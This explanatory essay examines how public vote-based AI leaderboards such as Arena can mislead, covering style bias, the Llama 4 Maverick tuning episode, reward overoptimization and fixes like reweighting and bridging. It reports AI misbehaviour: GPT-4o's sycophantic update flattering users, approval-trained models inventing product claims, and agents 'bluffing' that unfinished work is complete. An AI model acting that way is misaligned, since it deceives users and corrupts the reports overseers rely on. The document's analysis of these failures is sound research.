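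The bias seems to extend beyond these 47 people. Mannering and colleagues tested five AI models that other researchers had trained on large sets of human ratings to predict which image people will prefer. They edited 100 photographs to vary 40 features, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, and checked which edits went with higher predicted ratings. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with predicted ratings in four of the five models. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to human raters put more weight on fidelity and on how well the picture matched the request.

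An attractive face might reasonably count toward a portrait's quality for someone who wants a flattering picture, but not for someone who asks for an ordinary-looking face. A leaderboard that combines votes on both kinds of request can't suit both people.

### Signs that voters notice quality

If voters responded only to appearances, better information wouldn't win votes without some visible sign of it. Miroyan and colleagues put two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other in Arena's ordinary text section, one that could search the web and one that couldn't. They removed the citations, so visitors had no list of sources to impress them. Across 544 battles the versions were almost even, with 143 wins for the searching version, 156 for the other and 245 ties. But when visitors wanted to look up a fact, they preferred the version that could search. (Its answers tended to include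 more exact dates, names and figures, which could themselves have acted as a cue.)

Visitors' votes also match expert judgments more often than chance. In Arena's founding paper, Chiang and colleagues report that visitors' votes matched those of expert raters well. For Search Arena, three experts judged a sample of 100 battles and agreed with the visitor 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is at least 9 percentage points either way.

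Some of the disagreement between voters and experts is legitimate, because only the voter knows exactly what they wanted. The effect of the rest on a ranking depends on whether it is random or systematic. Voters would agree with experts 68% of the time if they followed the experts' judgement in 36% of battles and tossed a coin in the others. That would narrow the gaps between models but leave their order the same. Voters could also reach 68% by choosing the longer answer whenever they disagreed with the experts, which would favour wordy models. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these cases, and it can't reveal a weakness that experts and voters share.

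Some apparent bias towards style may be a preference for answers that are easier to use. A person installing a program will probably make fewer mistakes with numbered steps than with one long paragraph, even if both contain the same information. LMSYS similarly says that people's preferences depend on how an answer is written as well as on its content. If quality means usefulness, a vote for the numbered steps is a vote for quality. This doesn't apply to formatting that makes an answer no easier to use, such as three headings on a two-sentence answer.

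To distinguish quality from the appearance of quality, a site could randomly show visitors the same answer with or without formatting and measure how quickly and accurately they find what they need. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such trials would need to measure more than votes, because visitors may also prefer headings that don't help them.

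## What happens when makers optimise for the votes?

A developer that tests 27 variants and releases the most popular one is choosing among models it has already built, so the systematic gap between the winner's score and its quality can't exceed the largest such gap in the pool. Using votes to decide how to build the next model can produce gaps that no earlier model had.

In the earlier example of 50 items, quality and the gap each had a standard deviation of 10 points. With unlimited votes, the winner averaged about 16 points above the mean on each. If the maker then produces 50 new versions of that winner, which vary as much as the first 50 did, and again keeps the one voters like best, quality and the gap each rise by about another 16 points. After five rounds, counting the first, each has risen by about 80 points. Choosing once from 250 items would have raised each by only about 20.

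Quality probably won't keep improving at that rate, because makers tend to fix the easy mistakes first. The table shows what happens if the variation in quality halves every round while the variation in the gap stays the same.

| Round | Score | Quality | Systematic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 57 | 21 | 36 |
| 3 | 80 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 103 | 23 | 80 |

By the fourth round, nearly all of the increase comes from the gap. The score still rises by about 23 points a round, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Quality never falls in this example, but it could if, for instance, a model left out useful content to make room for compliments.

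### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena score of 1,417, enough for second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this version wasn't the one people could download, and that Meta's own materials described it as "optimized for conversationality".

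Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In the statement Willison reproduced, Arena also said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and promised to rank the public version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in those battles as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that models' scores often differed only marginally, so the 30-place gap between the two versions doesn't measure how strongly voters preferred the experimental one.

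Length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference. When Arena adjusted for them, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Its score fell by 110 points, to 1,307, but its rivals' scores presumably fell too, since it dropped only three places. The rest of its advantage could have come from better answers or a friendlier tone, which the adjustment didn't account for.

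The Verge notes that Meta hadn't explicitly broken Arena's rules. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test sets. A company can tune a model for voters without doing that if it knows what kind of answer they tend to like.

Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning (*Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). He also said that optimising too much for such benchmarks had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback in Meta's assistant.

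Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Neither man was neutral, since Zuckerberg was explaining why the public model ranked so low and LeCun was leaving to start his own company. But their accounts agree that Meta could raise a model's score by tuning it for the test.

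Anyone who chose Maverick for its second place got a different model from the one voters had rated. Arena's later rule addresses this by requiring developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The rule wouldn't stop a developer from releasing the tuned version. The score would then apply to the released model, but some of it could still reflect tone or presentation.

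### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It had trained the updated model partly on users' approval. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

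In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score highly. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

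A modest shift in the weights can reverse what the training rewards. Say the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, training favours the frank answer when

$$0.8(1-w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w$$

which is true when $w$ is below one third. At a weight of 30% the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69, and at 40% the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

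Before the launch, OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

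The thumbs data probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. The company still considers the thumbs signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Training on Arena data

Meta and OpenAI changed several things at once, so neither case isolates the effect of training on public preferences. Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, varying only how many of the training examples came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

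They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 challenging requests from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. With 500 requests, chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 26 percentage points. Singh and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate, because they did not try to find the best mixture or settings.

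Arena objected that the experiment doesn't directly measure performance on its ranking, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that figure comes from the models used to check ArenaHard. The correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect it to weaken. Arena is right that the result doesn't show that a model's success on the site would double.

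Arena data made the model much better at satisfying an AI judge on Arena's kind of request, but its scores on MMLU, the only other test, stayed flat. The flat scores don't rule out a real improvement, because fixing someone's program and answering a multiple-choice question about history are different abilities, and practice at the first may not help much with the second.

Some of the benefit on the real site could come from repeated requests. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests in their December 2024 sample came up again word for word in January 2025. A developer that trains a model on one month's requests is therefore also training it on some of the next month's. This makes the model better at those requests, but its score would overstate how well it handles new ones.

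### When the audience can't check

A maker can also win votes by making things up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people, who read two messages and chose one. They saw only the messages, with no product description or article to check them against.

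El and Zou trained models in two ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate whichever message most of the audience had preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the reasons each simulated person gave. They tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per setting, using GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows results for the second method.

| Setting and model | Share of votes against the untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
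|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, one trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

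The abstract's 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen, a different model. Some changes are very small. If GPT-4o checked one sales pitch per product, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance.

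The general pattern is harder to dismiss. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the problems they measured increased after training in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful.

Real people seem to share at least some of the simulated audience's tastes. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, people chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), a lead of about 43 points on Arena's scale. This shows that a model can learn from a simulated audience how to win real votes. It doesn't show that people were rewarding false claims, because the test covered only sales, where Llama's misleading pitches had barely increased.

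### The rise and fall of the true score

El and Zou made only one pass through their training data. Researchers have studied what happens as optimisation continues since at least 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from pairwise votes to predict which answer people will prefer. A developer can use a reward model to score millions of answers without asking people to rate them.

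Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the public because asking people at every stage would have cost too much. They used it to choose between answers in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models to predict those choices. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the truth. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the large model's score began to fall while the small model's was still rising.

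They optimised in two ways, which correspond to picking and changing. The first, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The true score then follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the predictor's mistakes drag it down. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Beyond that point, further optimisation makes the answers worse, and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone.

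Picking the best of $n$ answers increases the distance $d$ slowly, because $d^2$ equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The distance is 1.7 for the best of 50 answers and only 3.2 for the best of 60,000, the largest number in the experiment.

The second way is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Its curve is $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with different constants, and it also rises and then falls. Each training step starts from the previous step's model, so in this experiment $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needs a larger $d$ than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, but it reached a slightly higher peak. A developer who uses it has to know when to stop, and can't tell that from the predicted score.

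Larger reward models and more votes gave better results and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 votes, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimised answers become unlike those the reward model learned from.

Fresh votes on the model's new answers should help with this. If a developer divides the training into $k$ stages and collects new votes for each, the formula predicts that the final true score will be $\beta d \log k$ higher. This gain was calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and the calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage.

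Later work found a similar curve in methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers in place of people. A correction for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of votes but never found a law for its effect. Developers therefore lacked a formula for how far they could optimise for a given set of votes before quality fell.

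Predicting the votes accurately isn't enough if the voters are wrong. Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out this second problem, in which people choose answers that only appear to do what they wanted. Fresh votes correct a reward model that predicts voters' choices badly, but if voters overlook errors in confident answers, a more accurate model won't penalise those errors either.

### Animations and music bred by votes

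Abstract art and music usually contain nothing for voters to overlook. Electric Sheep, which the artist Scott Draves started in 1999, is a screensaver that shows slowly changing abstract animations called sheep. A set of numbers, like a genome, determines how each sheep looks. Viewers vote for the sheep they like, and popular ones produce offspring through mutation and by combining their numbers with those of other sheep. People can also add sheep they have designed by hand.

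Draves analysed 11 weeks of this process in *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* (2005). He concluded that it amplified its human contributors' creativity more than it optimised a score. The votes still helped to spread good designs.

DarwinTunes did the same with music, but without human designers. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch, Burt and Leroi, 2012) describes how 6,931 listeners rated short loops of computer-generated sound. The better-liked loops became parents of the next generation, with mutations, and this continued for 2,513 generations. To measure progress, the researchers also had listeners rate loops from different generations in random order. The loops became much more appealing over roughly the first 500 or 600 generations, partly because their chords and rhythms improved, and then levelled off.

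The researchers looked for the cause with the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into two parts. If $z$ is a loop's appeal and $w$ is its number of offspring, then

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first part is the effect of selection, which is positive when appealing loops have more offspring. The second is the average difference in appeal between offspring and their parents. If selection raises the average by 0.3 points but the offspring are 0.3 points less appealing than their parents, the average stays the same. The researchers concluded that the plateau was mostly due to the second part. A plausible reason is that replacing half of a loop with material from another does more damage when the loop has a well-developed rhythm and harmony.

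Progress stopped because the breeding process couldn't reliably pass on what made the better loops good. Listeners could still tell better loops from worse ones, so the votes hadn't become a bad measure of what they liked. A crowd score can therefore stop rising for reasons unrelated to Goodhart's law.

### If millions prefer it, what is wrong?

In 2025, Arena defended optimising for preferences against its critics. In a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, it called helping models to suit millions of people "a positive thing". In a longer written reply, it said that any substantial gain in score has to come from a substantially better model.

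There is a good case for this view, because people use chatbots for their own purposes and usually know better than a researcher whether an answer helped. Many requests, such as the one for a weekend in Lille, have no correct answer. The experiment by Gao and colleagues also suggests that optimising for predicted preferences at first helps satisfy the real ones, and a developer that stops near the peak keeps that benefit. For DarwinTunes the view seems entirely right, since a listener who enjoys a loop can't be mistaken about enjoying it.

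But people often prefer an answer because they believe something about it, for example that it is accurate. So the useful test is again whether voters would change their minds if they knew more. For example, a tuned model might win 640 of 1,000 votes against its predecessor, a lead of 100 rating points. If the voters then checked both answers, 150 of its 640 supporters might find an error they had missed and switch sides, while 30 of the other 360 switched to the tuned model. It would then have 520 votes and a lead of 14 points. If quality means what these voters would choose once they knew the facts, the other 86 points were a systematic gap between the score and quality.

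A customer who chose the watch case for its silicone would presumably change their mind on learning that it was made of something else. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that some Arena voters would do the same after learning of an answer's errors, because people missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. But someone who liked the experimental Maverick for its cheerful tone might check every fact and like it just as much. Arena records only voters' first judgement, so its votes can't show which kind of voter is more common.

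Checking the facts wouldn't catch every bad answer. A person who asks whether to quit a job and gets enthusiastic support may find nothing false in the answer and still regret following it. For advice like this, a better test is whether people are still satisfied later. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback.

If Zuckerberg's remark about Meta's assistant was right, tuning for benchmarks like Arena didn't give Meta the product that people used most or rated best. Arena votes and the assistant's usage and ratings all reflect people's preferences, but Arena's voters judge a few answers from unnamed models, while the assistant's users can decide every day whether to come back.

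## Which repairs work, and what does each leave unsolved?

Luck is the easiest part of a score to correct for, because we can estimate its likely size from the number of votes. Correcting the systematic gap between scores and quality requires outside information or an assumption, for example about who should have voted or which features shouldn't count.

### Fresh votes, shrinkage and rank ranges

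A site can remove the luck from a winner's score by collecting fresh votes. It can also do so without waiting, by splitting its existing votes at random, much as Xu and colleagues split benchmark tasks, and scoring the leader of one half on the other. For a model with 43,000 votes, this raises the standard error from 1.7 points to 2.4, but the selection no longer inflates the score. The site should keep each person's votes together in one half, because otherwise a few enthusiasts could help a model win in one half and then inflate its score in the other.

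Collecting new votes helps less if the site then picks the best of the new scores. In the earlier example of ten equally good models with 3,000 votes each, the leader's score was nearly 10 points too high on average. If the site gives the top three another 3,000 votes each and announces the best new score, that score will still be about 5 points too high. The site also has to keep the new score however it turns out. Singh and colleagues complained that some developers could retract scores from Arena, and a developer who can retract a disappointing score can try again.

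Shrinking scores towards the average, as the Bayesian average does, needs no new votes. If models' long-run scores average 1,450 points with a standard deviation of 40, a new model with 1,000 votes and a score of 1,540 drops to 1,534. An older model with 40,000 votes stays at 1,536 and now ranks above it.

It is hard to choose which average to shrink a model's score towards. A leading company's new flagship probably isn't a typical model, so shrinking its score towards the average of all models underrates it. The average of the company's own earlier models would usually be a better guide, but then a small company with a breakthrough would rank below a famous one with identical votes. The 40-point spread also includes lasting differences in features such as layout and tone. Shrinkage therefore estimates the score that unlimited votes would give, which still contains the systematic gap.

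In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives models a calibrated rating while human votes accumulate. Such a rating is less noisy than a score based on few votes, but it may be biased. If it is typically off by 15 points, it is more accurate than the human score only until the model has about 530 votes. AI judges would be a risky source for such ratings, since Arena found in September that they choose their own responses 70% more often than people do.

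Publishing a range of ranks leaves the scores alone and shows how uncertain the order is. Arena has done this since November 2025, but its explanation treats two models as tied whenever their rank spreads overlap, which isn't quite right:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,495 to 1,505 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,492 | 1,487 to 1,497 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,484 | 1,479 to 1,489 | 2 to 3 |

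The rank spreads of A and C overlap because either model could be second. But A is second only if B is really the best of the three, and C is second only if B is really the worst. The score intervals of A and C don't overlap, so C is never ahead of A. Scores and margins are therefore better than rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

Rank ranges, including those in RULER, also describe only sampling error. A model with a range of 1 to 3 could easily rank tenth for accuracy.

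### Estimating each rater's reliability

Some raters click at random, and a site can try to give their votes less weight. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a reliability $q$ for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model. The rater makes a real judgement with probability $q$ and otherwise tosses a coin. If $p$ is the chance that A wins a real judgement, the chance that this rater picks A is

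$$qp + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

Nobody knows $q$ or $p$ at the start, so the computer estimates them in repeated rounds. In each round, it uses its current estimates to calculate how likely each vote is to be a real judgement, then weights the votes by those likelihoods to re-estimate the scores and the raters' reliability. It stops when the estimates settle. If a rater's reliability is 0.8 and A should beat B 90% of the time, a vote for A gets a weight of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 0.88, and a vote for B gets 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 0.44. The vote for B counts about half as much, and it also lowers the rater's estimated reliability, which reduces the weight of the rater's other votes.

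Aczel and colleagues tested the method, called BBQ, on several datasets. They repeatedly drew new samples of raters and checked whether the ranking still put the right item first. They took the right answer from the official leaderboard of a 2024 contest for a dataset comparing 28 image compression methods, and from the study's public leaderboard for HUMAINE.

| Dataset | Right winner, plain Bradley-Terry | Right winner, BBQ |
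|---|---|---|
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| Image compression, everyone | 75.3% | 99.3% |
| HUMAINE | 97.4% | 98.5% |

The plain model also shrinks scores slightly because of its Bayesian assumptions. BBQ helped greatly when some raters were poor, but hardly at all when all were good. It mostly helped identify the winner, and the rest of the order barely changed. Screening seems to have mattered more, since raters who had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display gave better results with the plain model than unscreened raters gave with BBQ.

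Two of the three authors worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells rankings of this kind. The method also needs several votes from each person, so it is of little use when visitors vote once and leave.

A more basic problem is that BBQ judges raters by how well they agree with everyone else. Among 62 unscreened raters, estimated reliability correlated at 0.72 with agreement with the final ranking. That is desirable if the dissenters were careless, but a careful rater with unusual taste would show the same pattern. Aczel and colleagues did not test how the method treats such raters.

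Majorities face this risk too. In the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers chose the prompted AI's passage 27% of the time when judging quality, while general readers chose it 57% of the time. If we treat each group as a single rater, the best-fitting version of the model follows the writers' preference and treats the readers' votes as random, unless the readers cast at least 11 times as many votes. This happens because the writers' preference is much more consistent, and the model treats consistency as reliability. Whether a publisher should also favor the writers' preference depends on whom the book is for.

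A site can catch raters who aren't looking by testing them on pairs with a known right answer, such as a sharp photograph and a blurred copy of it. These tests don't penalise anyone's taste, but they miss people who pass them and then skim everything else.

### Reweighting the crowd

If a site knows who its voters are, it can give more weight to groups that vote too rarely. The weight is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the votes. The table applies this to 1,000 votes in the earlier example of a site with mostly younger voters:

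| Group | Votes | Votes for A | Census share | Weight | Weighted votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 480 | 30% | 0.375 | 180 |
| Older | 200 | 90 | 70% | 3.5 | 315 |
| Total | 1,000 | 570 | 100% | | 495 |

Weighting puts B narrowly ahead, but the result is less precise because it depends mostly on 200 older voters. The effective number of votes, usually calculated as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 1,000 to about 390.

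Large weights also make manipulation easier. If 50 of A's supporters falsely claim to be older and vote for it, A's weighted share rises from 49.5% to 57.2%. Without weights, the same 50 votes would raise its share only from 57% to 59%.

Weighting by age assumes that the older people who vote are like the older people who don't. If those who visit an AI site are unusually keen on A, and only 35% of older people in general would choose it, A's true share would be 42.5%, and the weighting would not reveal this. HUMAINE's census weights have the same limitation. Before Arena and the French site compar:IA could use this method, they would have to find out their voters' ages, which many visitors might not want to give.

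### A ranking with something for everyone

Even a perfectly representative average can serve a large group badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes six models, *a* to *f*, which 60% of users rank in alphabetical order and 40% rank in reverse. The Bradley-Terry ranking is alphabetical, so its top three models are the second group's three least favourite.

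Their remedy comes from the theory of electing committees. A leaderboard is stable at $k$ if no model outside the top $k$ is preferred to all $k$ of them by more than $1/k$ of users. In this example, 40% of users prefer *f* to everything above it, so the ranking is stable at two, where the limit is 50%, but not at three, where it is 33%. Moving *f* up to third place fixes this, because every user then has a favourite in the top three.

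The condition has no effect on first place, because with $k = 1$ the limit is 100% of users, which nothing can exceed. Stability therefore can't determine which company has the leading model.

Ordinary vote totals don't contain enough information to apply it. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population that gives exactly the same result for every pair of models, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, so the alphabetical top three suits them all. To tell the two populations apart, a site has to know how the same person voted on several pairs. Their method therefore shows each user a series of pairs, choosing later pairs based on earlier answers. It looks for a few models that satisfy many users, sets those users aside, and repeats this with the people who are still poorly served.

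The new method was tested in a simulation built from a public release of about 140,000 Arena votes, covering the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had a ranking close to that category's Bradley-Terry ranking. When users within a category differed little, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and the top five. For the top four, this meant that more than a quarter of users preferred some excluded model to all four. With moderate differences, only the top five was unstable. With large differences, the ranking was stable because there were no longer any large groups with a shared favourite. Both versions of the new method were stable in every case.

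These results are better than the theory guarantees. The version with a proof has a guaranteed limit of roughly $64/k$ instead of $1/k$. For a ranking of 20 models, that limit is always more than 100%, so it rules nothing out. The simulation also gives each user one fixed order of preference. Someone who asks for code in the morning and a poem in the evening might vote inconsistently, and Haghtalab and colleagues leave that case to future work.

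A stable ranking is also easy to misread. Once *f* is third, it ranks above *d*, even though 60% of users prefer *d*. A model's position shows how much it adds to the models above it, so the ordinary score is still the one to use for finding the best single model for the average user.

### Adjusting for style

Arena's style adjustment covers only the features that someone has thought to measure, and it may subtract real merit along with the padding.

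The earlier example of 50 items shows how the two errors trade off. With unlimited votes, the winner's quality averaged 15.9 points. An adjustment that removes half the gap's variance and nothing else raises that average to 18.4. But if it also removes a quarter of the variance in quality, the average falls to 15.1, slightly lower than with no adjustment.

Developers can also adapt to the adjusted score. If length no longer earns points, a developer who trains a model for that score has more reason to work on charm or flattery. The site can adjust for tone too, but it can only correct for tricks that somebody has already noticed.

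Another option is to measure a quality such as accuracy directly and add it to the score. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models on the factual accuracy of their responses as well as on votes. This helps readers who care about accuracy, if the fact-checking is sound, but someone still has to decide how heavily to weigh errors against votes.

Developers can combine votes with explicit standards during training too. In October, Arena reported doing this with 5 million of its own votes on images, and the method moved FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image model, up to second place on Arena's leaderboard. Because that leaderboard is based on votes, the ranking shows that voters liked the results, but not whether the explicit standards preserved qualities that voters overlook.

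### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging ranks a work highly only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not, and X shows a note to everyone only if it passes this test.

The core of X's published method predicts each rating as

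$$\text{rating} = \mu + h_u + h_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $h_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive, so shared views explain part of the approval. $h_n$ is the note's remaining appeal, across viewpoints, and it has to pass a threshold. The fitting procedure penalises large values of $h_n$ more heavily than those of $f_n$, so a note gets a high $h_n$ only when shared views can't account for its ratings.

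Suppose 80% of raters are on the left and 20% on the right. 90% of the left and 10% of the right like Note 1, while 60% of each side like Note 2. A simple average puts Note 1 ahead, by 74% to 60%. Bridging attributes most of Note 1's support to its politics and compares the midpoints between the two sides' approval rates. Note 2 wins because its midpoint is 60% and Note 1's is 50%. Unlike reweighting, bridging doesn't require knowing raters' age or party, because it infers their viewpoints from how they rated other notes.

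The notes that pass have a good record on at least one contested subject. In a 2024 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of a sample of 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes in 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Some of those were surely poor or unnecessary, but an accurate note also fails if one side refuses to accept it.

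In fiction, bridging would favour stories that both trained writers and general readers like. That might be ideal for choosing a book that a whole town will read, but it would be a bad way to find the best experimental novel, which many readers may dislike for the same reasons that others love it. Bridging also conflicts with stability here. In the six-model example, bridging favours a middle model such as *c* or *d*, which nobody ranks last, while stability promotes *f*, which 40% of users love and everyone else likes least.

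Bridging also can't correct a weakness that both sides share. People on the left and right may disagree about immigration but still both trust a confident tone and a long list of sources. This matters more now that AI programs write some notes. X opened a pilot for AI note writers in July 2025. People still rate these notes, and the usual test decides which appear.

In a 2025 paper, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li and colleagues, some of whom are on the Community Notes team, argue for this arrangement because AI could cover many more posts and developers could train it on raters' reactions. But they warn that if helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, polished but misleading notes may be more likely to pass. Better models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder to spot.

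In a hypothetical system where 90% of proposed notes are accurate, and 20% of accurate notes but only 2% of false ones pass the test, about 1% of displayed notes would be false. If an AI writer were accurate only half the time, but wrote false notes persuasive enough that 10% of them passed, a third of its displayed notes would be false, assuming its accurate notes still passed at 20%. Raters on both sides would have approved every one of those notes.

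### Replacing votes with outcomes

A site can also record what happens when people use a model, instead of asking which answer they prefer. In June 2026 Arena began ranking agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or command line. The site assigns a model to each session at random and records how the work goes, without pairwise votes.

Random assignment improves on ordinary usage figures. If people chose their own models, the best ones might get the hardest tasks and look worse. With random assignment, every model gets the same mix of users and tasks on average, so Arena can subtract the average result for an even mix of models from the average result for one model. It calls the difference "net improvement". In August 2026, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a net improvement of 12.19%.

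The original ranking averaged five signals, and all of them are proxies:

| Signal | What counts as a good result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user presses "approve" | Errors the user hasn't found |
| Praise and complaints | Praise outnumbers complaints | The views of people who make no comment |
| Steerability | The user accepts a correction | Whether the correction works |
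| Recovery from errors | Few further commands before one runs | Whether that command achieves anything |
| Tool hallucination | The agent calls only tools that exist | Whether it uses them well |

The first three repairs still depend on what users notice and choose to report. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Users who believe the work is complete will press "approve". Random assignment doesn't help with this, and it doesn't ensure that the users who respond are alike across models. If one model annoys some users so much that they leave without pressing anything, the remaining verdicts will make it look better than it is.

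The last two signals come from the computer's own records, so a pleasant tone can't affect them. But a developer could train an agent to follow every failed command with a trivial one that always runs. The five signals counted equally, so a gain of 10 percentage points in error recovery added 2 points to the overall result, as much as the same gain in confirmed success.

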